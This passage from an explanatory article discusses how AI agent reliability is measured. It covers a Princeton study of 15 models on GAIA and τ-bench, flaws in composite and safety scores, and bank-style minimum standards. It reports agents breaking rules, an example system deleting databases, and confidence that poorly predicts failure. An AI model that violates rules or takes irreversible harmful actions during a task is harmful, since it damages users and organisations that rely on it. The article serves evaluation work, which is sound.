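| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether its confidence is higher when it succeeds, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how serious its violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA contains 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the rest. The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also gave them reworded instructions, altered data formats and tools that sometimes failed.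 They set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it, so agents run at higher temperatures may be less consistent.

The consistency of results on a task is (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of attempts that succeeded. It equals 1 if all attempts end the same way and 0 if they split evenly. Four successes in five attempts give 0.36. An earlier version of the study mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so its consistency figures are out of date. The corrected formula has a smaller flaw. With five attempts per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 0.2 instead of 0.

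In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' scores averaged over the two benchmarks ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% for accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 for overall reliability. The least accurate agent had the fifth-highest consistency of results, presumably because it failed most tasks every time. Agents handled faulty tools well, but they lost between 4% and 24% of their accuracy when the instructions were reworded.

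The most accurate agent's confidence was a poor guide to whether it had succeeded. The chance that its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The best agent on this measure scored 0.75. Checking only the most accurate agent's low-confidence answers would therefore be of little help in finding its mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. This contrast arises partly because even the least reliable agent scored 0.69, which leaves little room for improvement. The most reliable agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 58% smaller than the least reliable agent's, and the equivalent figure for accuracy is 76%. Reliability still varies less than accuracy by this measure, but the difference is much smaller than in the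 raw scores.

### Why safety is outside the overall score

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because violations are "inherently a tail phenomenon". An agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm the other 1%, and good scores on the other dimensions would hide this. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead.

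Their safety score is still an average, however:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

The agent in their example would score 0.99. Systems A and B would also score 0.99 if a judge graded losses of 10 as low severity and losses of 1,000 as high. The formula hides the difference between them because a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one.

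The same thing happens with the real agents. The agents that rank second and third for overall reliability have safety scores of 0.97 and 1.00. On severity, which is measured separately and where 1 is harmless, they score 0.47 and 0.88. A buyer who read only the safety scores could miss this difference. The severity scores are uncertain because these agents broke a rule on only about 6% and 1% of tasks. Publishing the number of violations at each level of severity, with a description of the worst ones, would help.

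### One overall score or separate minimum standards?

An overall reliability score can hide differences just as a CEP does. Two of the 15 agents score 0.80:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 62% |
| Consistency of results | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 96% | 80% |

The second agent is the better choice for a company whose software always sends requests in the same words. Its advantage is smaller when customers write their own requests, because it loses more of its accuracy when the wording changes. The score can also vary between kinds of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other.

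A composite score is still useful. Twelve separate numbers rarely put 15 agents in a clear order, but a single number lets researchers rank them and track progress over time. It also gives developers a target. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a newsletter article by members of the Princeton team, announces plans for a reliability index that they hope will encourage companies to invest in reliability. If the formula is published, anyone can see and dispute its weights. Readers who have only the twelve numbers will also weigh them, but less openly.

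The main objection to a composite score is that it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, so that consistency could offset sending money to the wrong account. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate minimum standards for this reason. A bank would publish a profile for each agent it uses, stating how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls surround it. The profile would also list pass-or-fail conditions called "floors". An agent that failed a safety floor could not receive a profile, however good its average performance.

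Hsu and colleagues also classify actions, largely by whether someone can undo them. For example, drafting a memo is fully reversible, and a wire transfer is not. A bank can use this classification to decide where it needs strict standards, even if it cannot quantify every possible loss. The profile applies only to the agent as tested, so a new model or a new kind of permitted action can invalidate it.

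Minimum standards also have weaknesses. When two agents score close to a limit, noise alone can make one pass and the other fail. Checking that an agent meets a standard for a very rare failure takes many tests, and standards do not help a buyer choose between two agents that meet them all. A buyer can avoid much of the conflict between minimum standards and single scores by using the standards to exclude unsuitable agents, then a composite score or the expected cost to choose among the rest.

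### A guide by decision

A 50% summary is often enough when mistakes do little harm and are easy to detect. Suppose a programmer uses an agent that succeeds half the time, and a reliable test rejects every wrong program. If the attempts are independent, five attempts will solve about 97% of tasks. The worst outcome is some wasted time, so the programmer doesn't need to know much about the tail. But retrying won't help if the agent always fails on the same half of the tasks.

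The test also has to reject wrong programs reliably. Suppose it accepts every correct program but also 5% of wrong ones, and the programmer keeps trying until it accepts something. About 5% of the accepted programs will be wrong if the agent is right half the time on every task, and about 31% if it is right 10% of the time. Retrying also works only if failed attempts do no damage.

A 50% summary can also be enough when testers already know the shape of the distribution, as with many satellite navigation receivers, or when they only want to follow a trend. The table covers these cases and others where the reader needs more than a 50% summary.

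| Decision | Is a 50% summary enough? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking progress across generations of models | Usually | A confidence interval, and a note of any change in the tasks |
| Using drafts that a person will check | Usually | The mean success rate, to estimate how much correction they will need |
| Retrying until an automatic test passes | If failures vary between runs | Pass@*k*, and the share of wrong results that the test accepts |
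| Estimating errors with a known distribution | Yes | Evidence that the distribution still applies under the new conditions |
| Finding out how to improve a system | No | Bias, dispersion and which failures occur together |
| Automating the same routine jobs every day | No | Pass^*k* on those jobs, with *k* equal to the number of successes needed in a row |
| Budgeting for many small losses | No | The mean loss, and whether many losses could happen at once |
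| Releasing a product to millions of people | No | The failure rate in realistic use, an upper bound on severe failures, and the prompts most at risk |
| Defending against people who can keep trying | No | The chance of any failure in *k* attempts, with *k* equal to the number an attacker could make |
| Allowing payments, deletions or other irreversible actions | No | A minimum standard for severe failures, and CVaR if the test is large enough to estimate it |

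The same agent can belong in several rows. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. A bank could let such an agent draft payment instructions for an employee to approve, but not let it send the money.

If a tester can add only one thing to the median, a short list of the worst outcomes is a good choice. It needs no extra samples and no formula for severity. For system B, the list would show five deleted databases in 1,000 runs. If a test is too small to catch any such failures, a reader can still use the number of runs to work out how common they could be.
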